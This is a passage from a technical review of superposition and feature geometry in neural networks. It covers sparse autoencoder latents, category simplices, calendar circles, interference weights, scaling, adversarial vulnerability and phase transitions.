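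The result of calculating the dimensionality of every latent in a dictionary would depend heavily on the dictionary's size, because the dimensionalities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. With 16,384 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, they average at most 0.14, and at most 4,608 latents could have a dimensionality of 1/2. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into several similar latents, each of them gets a smaller fraction.

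Looking for the shapes directly would probably be better, for example by searching for pairs of latents with a cosine similarity near −1, or groups of three near −½, that are almost orthogonal to everything else. Such large overlaps practically never occur by chance in 2,304 dimensions, and features missing from the dictionary don't affect these overlaps. But an opposite pair could also represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, because latents are never negative and an autoencoder needs two of them for such a quantity. Researchers would have to show that the two latents stand for unrelated things, such as French and dogs.

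*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from a dictionary of this size. If all features have length 1, the crowding along a direction in the toy network's shapes ranges from 1 for a feature with its own dimension to 2 for an opposite pair and 8/3 for the antiprism. The dictionary's latents were much less evenly spread. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the variance of their directions fell roughly as a power law over the first 100 principal components, with an exponent of −0.47, so the first component had almost nine times the variance of the hundredth. In the first layer and a late one, the ratio was about three. A mixture of the toy network's shapes would not produce a ninefold gap, although splitting in the dictionary might exaggerate the measured gap.

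### Triangles that come from meaning

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported polytopes, but of a different kind. They studied only the model's last step, which scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activations with that token's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a direction represents "animal". Adding it to the activations should make animal words more likely without favoring one animal over another. It must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, and Park and colleagues showed that, with a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word is zero. They used this to give each concept a vector with a definite length. They also proved that the vectors of a hierarchy must then be related by right angles, as in this made-up example:

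- animal: (1, 0, 0)
- mammal: (1, 1, 0)
- bird: (1, −0.5, 0.87)
- fish: (1, −0.5, −0.87)

The vector for each kind of animal is the "animal" vector plus an orthogonal vector. The three kinds form a triangle, as in the toy network, but the triangle is centered on "animal" rather than on the origin. "Mammal" and "bird" therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.25, compared with −0.5 for two features in the toy network's triangle. The three vectors also span three dimensions, while the toy network fits three features into two.

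Triangles and tetrahedra are simplices, shapes in which no corner lies on a line or plane through the others. In *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster on the same work, Park, Choe and colleagues explain that a category forms a simplex if the model can give its members any combination of probabilities. If "bird" lay halfway between "mammal" and "fish", its score would always be the average of the other two, so the model could never make birds the most likely. The simplex arises because the model must be able to express all these combinations, not because it is short of dimensions. Park and colleagues suggest that their work partly explains the toy network's polytopes. Prieto and colleagues consider those polytopes different from the category simplices, and the positive overlaps support their view.

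To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 957 groups of nouns and verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each group, they estimated a vector in Gemma 2B from 70% of the words. For the nouns, the remaining words had about the predicted dot product with their group's vector, and random words had a dot product near zero. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the scores of reptiles relative to mammals by −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so some pairs of words moved considerably.

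### Would any categories do?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, such as one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories also formed simplices and were similarly orthogonal. Animal categories formed simplices even with untrained token vectors. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to "sadness", although one might expect them to point in the opposite direction.

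They attributed much of this to a step called whitening. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescale the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction, which tends to make the vectors orthogonal. If "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" end up at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the vector for their category is the average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from "toaster" leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is orthogonal to the category vector whatever the words mean. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can only be approximately orthogonal, but in high dimensions that is often enough to produce a similar result.

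Park replied with a stricter control. If every word used to estimate "mammal" is also used to estimate "animal", the two vectors can be related for the reason just given, so the researchers chose a separate 70% of the words for each category. With these separate samples, the right angles remained for the original token vectors but disappeared when the researchers shuffled them, giving cosine similarities of around −0.2.

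This is good evidence that meaning contributes to the right angles in the hierarchy. It does not make the simplices any more informative, because a few vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form a simplex.

If the representation of "mammal" includes that of "animal", a general "animal" latent can fail to activate on mammals. Chanin and colleagues found this problem, called absorption, in latents for a word's first letter. Park and colleagues suggest representing "animal" and "what distinguishes mammals from other animals" separately. Their whitening method works only for the final layer, so it does not show whether earlier layers have the same structure.

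### Clusters of related latents

Li and colleagues tested whether latents that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, divided each into blocks of 256 tokens, and grouped latents that tended to be active in the same blocks. They then regrouped the latents using only their directions. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels, which rules out chance but is a poor measure of how strong the relationship is. One group consisted mainly of latents for code and mathematics.

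This fits the toy network, which places correlated features side by side when space is short, only if the latents tend to be active in the same vector. A language model has a separate vector for each token, and latents for "theorem" and "lemma" might often be active in the same block but never on the same token. The toy results would then predict a negative overlap. Similar directions could also mean that both latents contain a common "mathematics" feature. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, so it is clearer evidence against randomly placed latents than for or against the toy network's rules.

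Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, such as the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" in word embeddings. Their first search among the latents found mostly noise. They then examined the activations of words in an early layer, using known relations such as countries and their capitals, and found that irrelevant properties distorted the shapes. The largest component of the differences between words mostly reflected word length.

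Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which labeled groups differ most, produced much clearer parallelograms. Some improvement is guaranteed because the method uses the labels to choose the directions. A test on word pairs that were not used to choose the directions would be more convincing.

Even perfect parallelograms would not be evidence of superposition. If "king" is the sum of "royal" and "male", "queen" is the sum of "royal" and "female", and "man" and "woman" are the same sums without "royal", the four words form a parallelogram even if the features are orthogonal. Olah calls this composition. A clear parallelogram among latents would suggest that the latents combine simpler features, as Leask and colleagues argued.

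### Does the arrangement itself carry information?

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that such structure calls for a different or additional theory. Suppose researchers had a perfect list of a layer's 100 million features and knew when each was active. If superposition were a complete explanation, they could give the features any set of nearly orthogonal directions, perhaps adjusted for correlations, and the layer would work equally well. Mendel thought replacing the directions this way would lose information the model needs.

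Mendel's main example was that language models represent the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Seven related features would be expected to have similar directions or lie in a small subspace, but that doesn't explain their order. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and if a network treated the days as interchangeable, the calendar's order would be no more likely than any other. Mendel also pointed to the rich structure in maps of latents and to the way general latents split into related ones.

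The missing theory might extend the superposition hypothesis with rules for how features are arranged, or it might replace the hypothesis. Mendel gave a thought experiment in support of replacing it. In a space where distance reflects meaning, a sentence about blue boats is close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. An autoencoder might find "blue" and "boat" latents there because they describe clusters in the data, even if the model computes with something else. There might also be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each circle and cluster.

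The argument depends on whether models use the arrangement and whether correlations are enough to explain it. Researchers have since tested both, mostly by studying how models represent days of the week and months of the year.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They excluded patterns that split into simpler features. A plane showing latitude and longitude doesn't count if the two vary independently, because each can be its own feature, and neither does a set of dog breeds if only one breed is present at a time. Points around a circle do count, because each coordinate restricts the other and both are usually nonzero.

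An autoencoder would probably represent a circle with many latents pointing to different parts of it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed alone. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on an automatic score for patterns that can't be split. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

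To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did no better than guessing, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

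For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the days of the week formed a circle. On a prompt about Monday, they moved the model's activation vector within this plane to the position for another day, such as Thursday. They replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts, so that the model could not get the day from there. In the early layers, this moved the model toward the answer for Thursday almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a Thursday prompt.

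They also tried positions that don't correspond to any day, at different angles and distances from the center. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell between Sunday and Monday, which suggests the circle represents a continuous quantity as well as seven separate labels.

This is strong evidence that models can use the arrangement of features, at least in this task. It is less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and did not know why. There might not be many, or the method might miss those with more than two dimensions.

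### Curves, and what the original hypothesis allowed

A circle suits quantities that repeat, but curves are useful for other quantities too. If a model represents counts along a straight line, any linear readout is highest at one end, so none can be highest at a count in the middle, such as 40. For the same reason, "bird" can't lie halfway between "mammal" and "fish". On a suitable curve, every count can have a linear readout that is highest at that count.

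*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The model represented this number as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Individual latents covered different stretches of the curve, so the dictionary divided one continuous quantity into several apparent features.

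The 2022 superposition hypothesis does not strictly rule out circles or curves. Any position in a plane is a sum of two directions with two strengths, and the hypothesis doesn't require the strengths to be independent. The weekday circle is then a pair of features, a sine and a cosine, that are active together. The toy experiments did not include a case in which the strengths are meaningful only in combination.

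Engels and colleagues therefore proposed a modest revision in which activations are sums of many sparse features, each with its own small subspace nearly orthogonal to the others. This keeps the central claim of superposition but means a single latent may be only part of a feature.

### Interference that helps

The toy networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists from Wikipedia help show how much of this structure comes from correlations. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples listed which words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

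A smaller case shows how interference can help. Suppose "pet" appears in a passage exactly when either "dog" or "cat" does, and "dog" and "cat" never appear together. The network can store these three features in two dimensions by giving each direction a squared length of 2/3. "Pet" overlaps with each animal by 1/3, and "dog" and "cat" overlap by −1/3. With no bias, the readouts are:

| Words in the passage | "dog" | "cat" | "pet" |
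|---|---|---|---|
| dog, pet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat, pet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the first row, "dog" gets 2/3 of its signal from its own direction and 1/3 from "pet". The readout for "cat" receives −1/3 from "dog" and 1/3 from "pet", which cancel. The network needs the ReLU only in the last row, which breaks the usual pattern. There, the ReLU removes a false signal of −1/3 for "cat".

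Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because a linear readout is enough. The earlier finding that linear networks never benefit from superposition assumed independent features, so the two results are compatible. Here the passages vary in only two independent ways, so two dimensions can represent all the variation, and PCA would find the same solution. Arguably, this isn't superposition in the most interesting sense, since the layer has enough dimensions once the correlations are taken into account.

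The example also complicates the search for polytopes, because reversing the direction for "pet" turns the arrangement into the toy network's triangle, and each feature has a dimensionality of 2/3 in both arrangements. A cluster of features at 2/3 in a large model would therefore not show that the model relies on a nonlinear function to remove interference.

Real text follows such patterns only approximately, so the trained networks combined both methods. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word appeared. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU prevented most false signals in passages that contained related words but not "Beatles".

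In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most common words. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a nonlinear readout. So even with realistic correlations, most of the words the network represented well still depended on the nonlinearity, as in the original experiments.

### Two sources of circles

The months form a circle in these networks because their occurrences are correlated, with "January" appearing more often with "February" than with "August". In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the months, although none of their directions were orthogonal. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became orthogonal sooner than the Roman numerals, which are rarer. Days of the week also formed a circle in a network trained on general web text.

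This weakens Mendel's main example, because correlations can produce the calendar order without a further rule. Mendel had allowed that a full description might include correlations, and disputed only that they would be enough. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, another study from 2026, traces hierarchies to a similar source.

But circles can also form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where the total returns to 0 after 112, and another to predict the compass direction between two US cities. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no number or city appeared more often with some partners than with others. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second laid out the cities as a map.

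In these cases, the network represents quantities needed for a calculation, such as a sine or a longitude. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the city network reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The researchers call features that represent such quantities value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there.

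The circles for days in language models could come from either source or both. A model might first learn the circle from how words occur together, and later learn to calculate with it. This would explain why GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions. The interventions in Mistral show that the model uses its circle, but not why the circle formed.

### Repair or replacement?

The Wikipedia experiments use the same network and measure of reconstruction error as the toy model, and the ReLU still removes much of the interference. The main change is to the data, and Elhage and colleagues had always presented their original data as a simplification. It no longer seems plausible that features in a large model generally spread out into regular shapes, because related features can be reconstructed better when they point in similar directions.

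The repair is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain value-coding features. A network that only reproduces its input has nothing to calculate. The evidence also still comes mostly from word lists. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and month circle in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to recall which words had already appeared. That task is much closer to their word lists than to ordinary language modeling.

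The revised account, like the original prediction about correlated features, is hard to disprove. A proper test would measure how often a large model's features occur together, use this to predict how much their directions overlap, and check the predictions on features not used to fit the theory. Li and colleagues came closest by finding that latents with similar directions tend to be active in the same blocks of text (less so in the first layer), but they did not predict the size of the overlaps.

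Unusual combinations can also test whether a network relies on familiar context. If it does, it should represent a feature less accurately when that context is missing, as with "dog" in a passage without "pet". *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July". In the Wikipedia network, "Christmas" had a readout of only about 0.2 when no other word was present. If large models also rely on familiar context, their readouts for "Christmas" should be weaker in passages about July than in passages about December, even when both contain the word.

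## Interference measured in large models, 2023 to 2026

Overlap between related features can help a network, but in the original toy network interference is only a harmful side effect of sharing dimensions. If the same is true in large models, interference should raise their loss, connect unrelated features, and leave the models vulnerable to inputs designed to maximize it. Researchers have looked for all three effects, and the clearest results still come from small networks.

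### Loss and the width of a model

A language model's loss falls approximately as a power of its size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that interference explains much of this pattern. They trained the toy network on up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, with one feature active per input on average, and varied the number of dimensions, m.

They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, so they didn't need to change the data. Ordinary weight decay makes the network drop features. A reversed version pulls the length of every feature's vector toward 1, so the network keeps them all.

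With weak superposition, the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones, and the loss comes from the features it leaves out. How quickly the loss falls as the network gets more dimensions depends on how often each feature occurs in the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2 and there are very many features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^0.2, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling m reduces the loss by only about 13%. For other frequency distributions, the loss may not follow a power law.

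With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. In m dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√m, as it is for random directions. Because the loss squares each error, it should be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions should halve it. Liu and colleagues fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency, all close to the expected 1. The loss was also lower than with weak superposition. The exponent rises above 1 when the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls more steeply than about 1/i^1.5, a threshold that they observed but could not derive.

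They then measured overlaps between the output-layer token vectors in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The tokens stood in for features. The vectors have to overlap because each model has far more tokens than dimensions.

The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. Apart from a constant that differs between model families and datasets, the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The researchers inferred a similar exponent, −0.88, from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

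The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because randomly chosen vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. An untrained output layer would therefore pass the same test. The result shows that training doesn't bunch the token vectors together very much. Liu and colleagues classify the models as strongly superposed because every token's vector has a substantial length. But an output layer has to score every token, whereas the toy network can ignore a feature. Tokens are also much simpler than the features researchers hope to find inside a model.

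The exponent for the loss is more interesting but harder to interpret, because larger models usually have more layers as well as more dimensions. Liu and colleagues argue that in a well-proportioned model, having too few layers should add about as much loss as having too few dimensions, so the total would still fall roughly as 1/m. This is plausible but untested. An earlier theory, which they mention, predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, because wider networks average out more noise, but they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. A stronger test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same size and compare their losses.

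### Connections that nobody needs

Interference also affects the connections between features. An earlier part of a transformer influences a later one by writing to the residual stream. The strength of the connection between two features is the dot product of the direction the first writes to and the direction the second reads from. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number.

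When features are in superposition, most pairs of features get a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the model are called interference weights. They make it hard to understand a model's general workings from its weights, even after a researcher has found the right features.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated the problem by reinterpreting the original toy network as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, 100 of the virtual weights are useful and the other 9,900 should be zero. When they trained a second network from different random weights, the useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar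 pattern when comparing two one-layer transformers.

In that first toy network, the useful weights were mostly larger than the interference weights, so one could ignore the small ones. This would not work for the transformer, where the latent for base64 text had useful and apparently useless weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit. They had some difficulty finding settings that worked, and asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Their example shows that superposition can produce this overlap, but not that it did so in the transformer.

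Researchers compared two definitions of an interference weight. One is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight that a network with enough room for all its features would have. The other depends on whether removing the weight raises the loss. Both take a great deal of computation to apply to a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

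The evidence from a large model is indirect. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), Anthropic had found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. Anthropic suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. Some could instead be useful connections between features so rare that they did not appear together in millions of tokens.

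### Testing the weights of a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson studied a model small enough to test directly. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The direct path from input tokens to output tokens alone has 16.8 million virtual weights, but training can adjust them only through two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total.

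To avoid polysemantic neurons, the researchers described the MLP layer with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The full set of connections among tokens, positions, latents and outputs came to 331 million virtual weights.

They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

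½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. Suppose w = 2 and s = 1. If p is 0.5, the weight scores 0.5 on that prediction, but if p is 0.001, it scores only 0.002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model have already ruled out its target.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove a weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. In the example with p = 0.001, if the output token is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0009 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

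One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in pieces. After "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts the plausible continuations "T" and "E" at the top.

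This example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so an imperfect dictionary can't explain the weight. It is less certain that a shortage of dimensions caused it. The model was trained on only about 98 million tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so some harmful weights may be left over from the random starting values. Repeating the experiment with a wider residual stream and longer training would help separate these two possible causes.

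Some large weights were helpful, such as the largest weights of a latent for Chinese text, which led to pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a latent for French word endings led to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

To see how many weights matter, Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
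|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38, so most of the virtual weights contribute very little. But keeping only 1% of them, about as many as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the predictions.

Computing helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation, so it was estimated for a random sample of 7,765. About 48% of these were helpful on average and 40% harmful, though many were too close to zero to tell. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. If the sample is representative and the effects add up, the harmful weights in the whole model increase the loss by roughly 0.5 nats per token. This estimate is crude because removing many weights at once can have quite different effects from removing them one by one.

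The harmful weights had only low or moderate effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same kind. This pattern is expected, because training puts strong pressure on connections that often change the predictions and very little on those that rarely do.

These results make it seem less likely that deleting interference weights will recover a simple circuit. In the sample, 2.4% of the weights are enough to keep 90% of the total benefit, but the same share of the whole model's weights would still be about 8 million, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is the choice of tokens and latents as units, and that the model might look much sparser if described in other units, such as parts of speech.

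### How many features a linear readout can recover

The cost of interference also depends on whether one asks about typical inputs or the worst possible ones. Garg and colleagues had shown that a fixed linear readout needs nearly k² dimensions if it must work for every combination of k active features. Vompa derived a much lower requirement for a weaker guarantee. If n features have random directions and the active ones are fixed without regard to those directions, the readout of every feature is within ε of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when the number of dimensions is at least

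(2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ).

The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k, the number of active features. For 50,000 features with 20 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,600 dimensions. Almost all the risk comes from false signals in the 49,980 inactive features, because they far outnumber the active ones.

Those 2,600 dimensions are not enough for every combination of active features. The typical overlap is about 0.02, so 20 active features usually produce a false signal of about √20 × 0.02 = 0.09. But someone who knew the directions could choose the 20 features that overlap most with a particular feature. Their overlaps would average about 0.07 and add up to a false signal of about 1.4, which is larger than a true signal of 1.

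*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds the same gap for the toy network's own readout, which includes a bias and a ReLU. In a layer with m dimensions and n features, this readout can handle on the order of m/log n active features if they are chosen at random, but only about √m if every combination must work. For 10,000 dimensions and 50,000 features, that is about 900 against 100, ignoring constant factors.

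Vompa checked the theory with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions. A bell-curve approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. The simulations drew feature directions at random, as the theory assumes, but related features in a trained model may overlap much more. The guarantee also covers only a single readout, and errors can build up when a network computes over several layers.

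The theory suggests that sparse autoencoders could also miss features that are packed too tightly. The usual encoder reads features in a single step, but Vompa notes that a transformer can recover them step by step over several layers, which is a more powerful method. A language model could then use features that the autoencoder can't read, though nobody has shown that language models do this.

### Attacks on the toy network

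An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network fail, such as an image of a truck with a few imperceptible pixel changes that make a classifier label it a car. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes such attacks easier, because an attacker can slightly activate many features whose overlaps with a target feature all push its readout in the same direction. In their toy network, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

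Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reproduced this result with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They then tried an attack that moves the whole input in the direction that most increases the total error. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dropped temporarily where the features formed opposite pairs. They did not explain the drop. It may occur because a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other feature, so an attacker has little interference to add up.

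Making features sparser changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also changed robustness directly, by training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and, at a given sparsity, represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap was about half that of an ordinary network. The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

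### Attacks on image classifiers

Nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing anything else, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust networks have less of it. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They measured how well sparse autoencoders could rebuild each network's activations, as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active latents, reconstructions were better for more robust networks.

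Gorton and Lewis could not think of a way for robustness to improve the reconstructions without reducing superposition. But sparse autoencoders can fail for many reasons. For example, training against attacks might make a network ignore fine detail, so its activations vary in fewer directions and are easier for any method to compress. A simple control would be to check whether PCA also reconstructs the robust networks' activations better.

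A strong attack also increased the average number of active latents in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. In the earlier stages, the increase was at most about 40%. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many overlapping features. The increase could also occur because the autoencoder was not trained on attacked images and represents unfamiliar activations poorly.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the directions a classifier uses for its classes, which can be read directly from its last layer without an autoencoder. They began with a small linear network in which each input provides evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there are classes.

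In such a network, the most efficient attack for turning one class into another changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the dot product of its direction with the difference vector, which is the target class's direction minus the original class's. For example, if the original class has the direction (1, 0), the target class (0, 1) and an unrelated class (0.6, −0.8), the difference vector is (−1, 1) and the dot products are −1, 1 and −1.4. The attack therefore changes the evidence for the unrelated class the most. If the unrelated class had its own dimension, the attack would not change the evidence for it.

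Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This agreement is not very surprising for a linear network, since the search follows the steepest direction, which the formula describes. More informatively, when the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts changed its answer without also changing the correct answer.

The small networks also suggest that an attack designed for one network often works on another because correlated inputs lead both to similar arrangements of the classes. When the inputs were independent, different training runs produced different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When Stevinson and colleagues correlated all the classes in a cycle, every run produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

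They then trained vision transformers on ordinary images, adding a narrow layer before the classifier. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how it would affect classes other than the original and the target. The table shows the results for a dataset with ten classes.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on normal images |
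|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89% |

The overlaps clearly shape attacks when the layer is very narrow. A layer with two dimensions also makes the classifier much less accurate, but Stevinson and colleagues found the same increase in overlap in another type of network, which kept more of its accuracy. Strong weight decay had a similar effect even without a narrow layer, because it made the activations vary in only a few directions.

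However, the correlation measures what else an attack changes, not why it succeeds. Attacks still worked on the networks with ten dimensions, where overlaps between classes explained little about the attacks. Features in the earlier layers of those networks may be in superposition, but testing this would require finding the features first.

### Explanations that don't need superposition

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks even if it represents only one feature. Suppose it reads that feature from 10,000 pixels, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, so that the weight vector has length 1. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the readout by about 0.01. If an attacker instead gives each change the same sign as its weight, the readout changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Goodfellow and co-authors proposed a similar explanation in 2015, in which many tiny changes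 add up because the network is roughly linear.

Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes such attacks possible but argue that superposition determines which directions are sensitive. In the one-feature example, the feature's own weights determine those directions.

In 2019, Ilyas and co-authors proposed another explanation, that networks rely on patterns that predict the correct label but that people can't see. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a network assigned them the wrong class, labeled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network performed well on normal images, which is easy to explain if the alterations contain real but invisible evidence for the class. Gorton and Lewis reply that the alterations could instead activate useful features through interference, so that the new network learns something about those features.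 The experiment alone doesn't favor either explanation.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause them. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so they expect superposition to matter most in networks with few dimensions relative to the number of features they represent.

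## The search for phase changes outside the toy network, 2023 to 2026

The toy network's phase diagram predicts abrupt changes, and researchers have looked for these in other networks. Discussions of the subject often run together three different claims:

- The best arrangement of features switches abruptly as their sparsity or importance varies.
- A network learns in sudden jumps, even though its data stay the same.
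- The features of a large model appear abruptly, either during training or as models get bigger.

The phase diagram is evidence only about which arrangement is best. Training can jump for other reasons. Linear networks, for example, don't benefit from superposition when features are independent, but they tend to learn the main directions in their data one after another, with plateaus in the loss between them. A switch in the best arrangement can also have no visible effect on training, because a network can get stuck in a worse arrangement.

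*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "phase transition" in an unrelated sense. Miao, Zhou and colleagues gradually removed single features from a trained model of 3D shapes, and used the term for the point where the error rose fastest. This kind of transition involves no training and no change in how the features are arranged.

### Jumps while the toy network trains

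Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality while they trained a network with many identical features, all of which ended up in opposite pairs. Before that, some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly when they jumped, very slightly the first time and more the second.

A smaller network, with three dimensions and six features in two correlated sets of three, also learned in distinct stages. It first learned a linear solution like that of PCA, then moved to a better nonlinear one, an octahedron in which each feature was opposite one from the other set. The route varied between runs.

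These results made Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps. If 10,000 features each lowered the loss by 0.0003 nats in a single step, at different times, the loss would fall by 3 nats without any visible jump. But features that form gradually can produce the same curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence either way.

### Jumps in training and jumps as data grows

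In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues studied the toy network with six features in two dimensions and exactly one feature active at a time. They showed that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero and training can linger.

They then compared training with Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on n examples. The arrangement with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Apart from smaller terms, the free energy is

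nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss and λ measures complexity. For the simplest arrangements, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights raises the loss.

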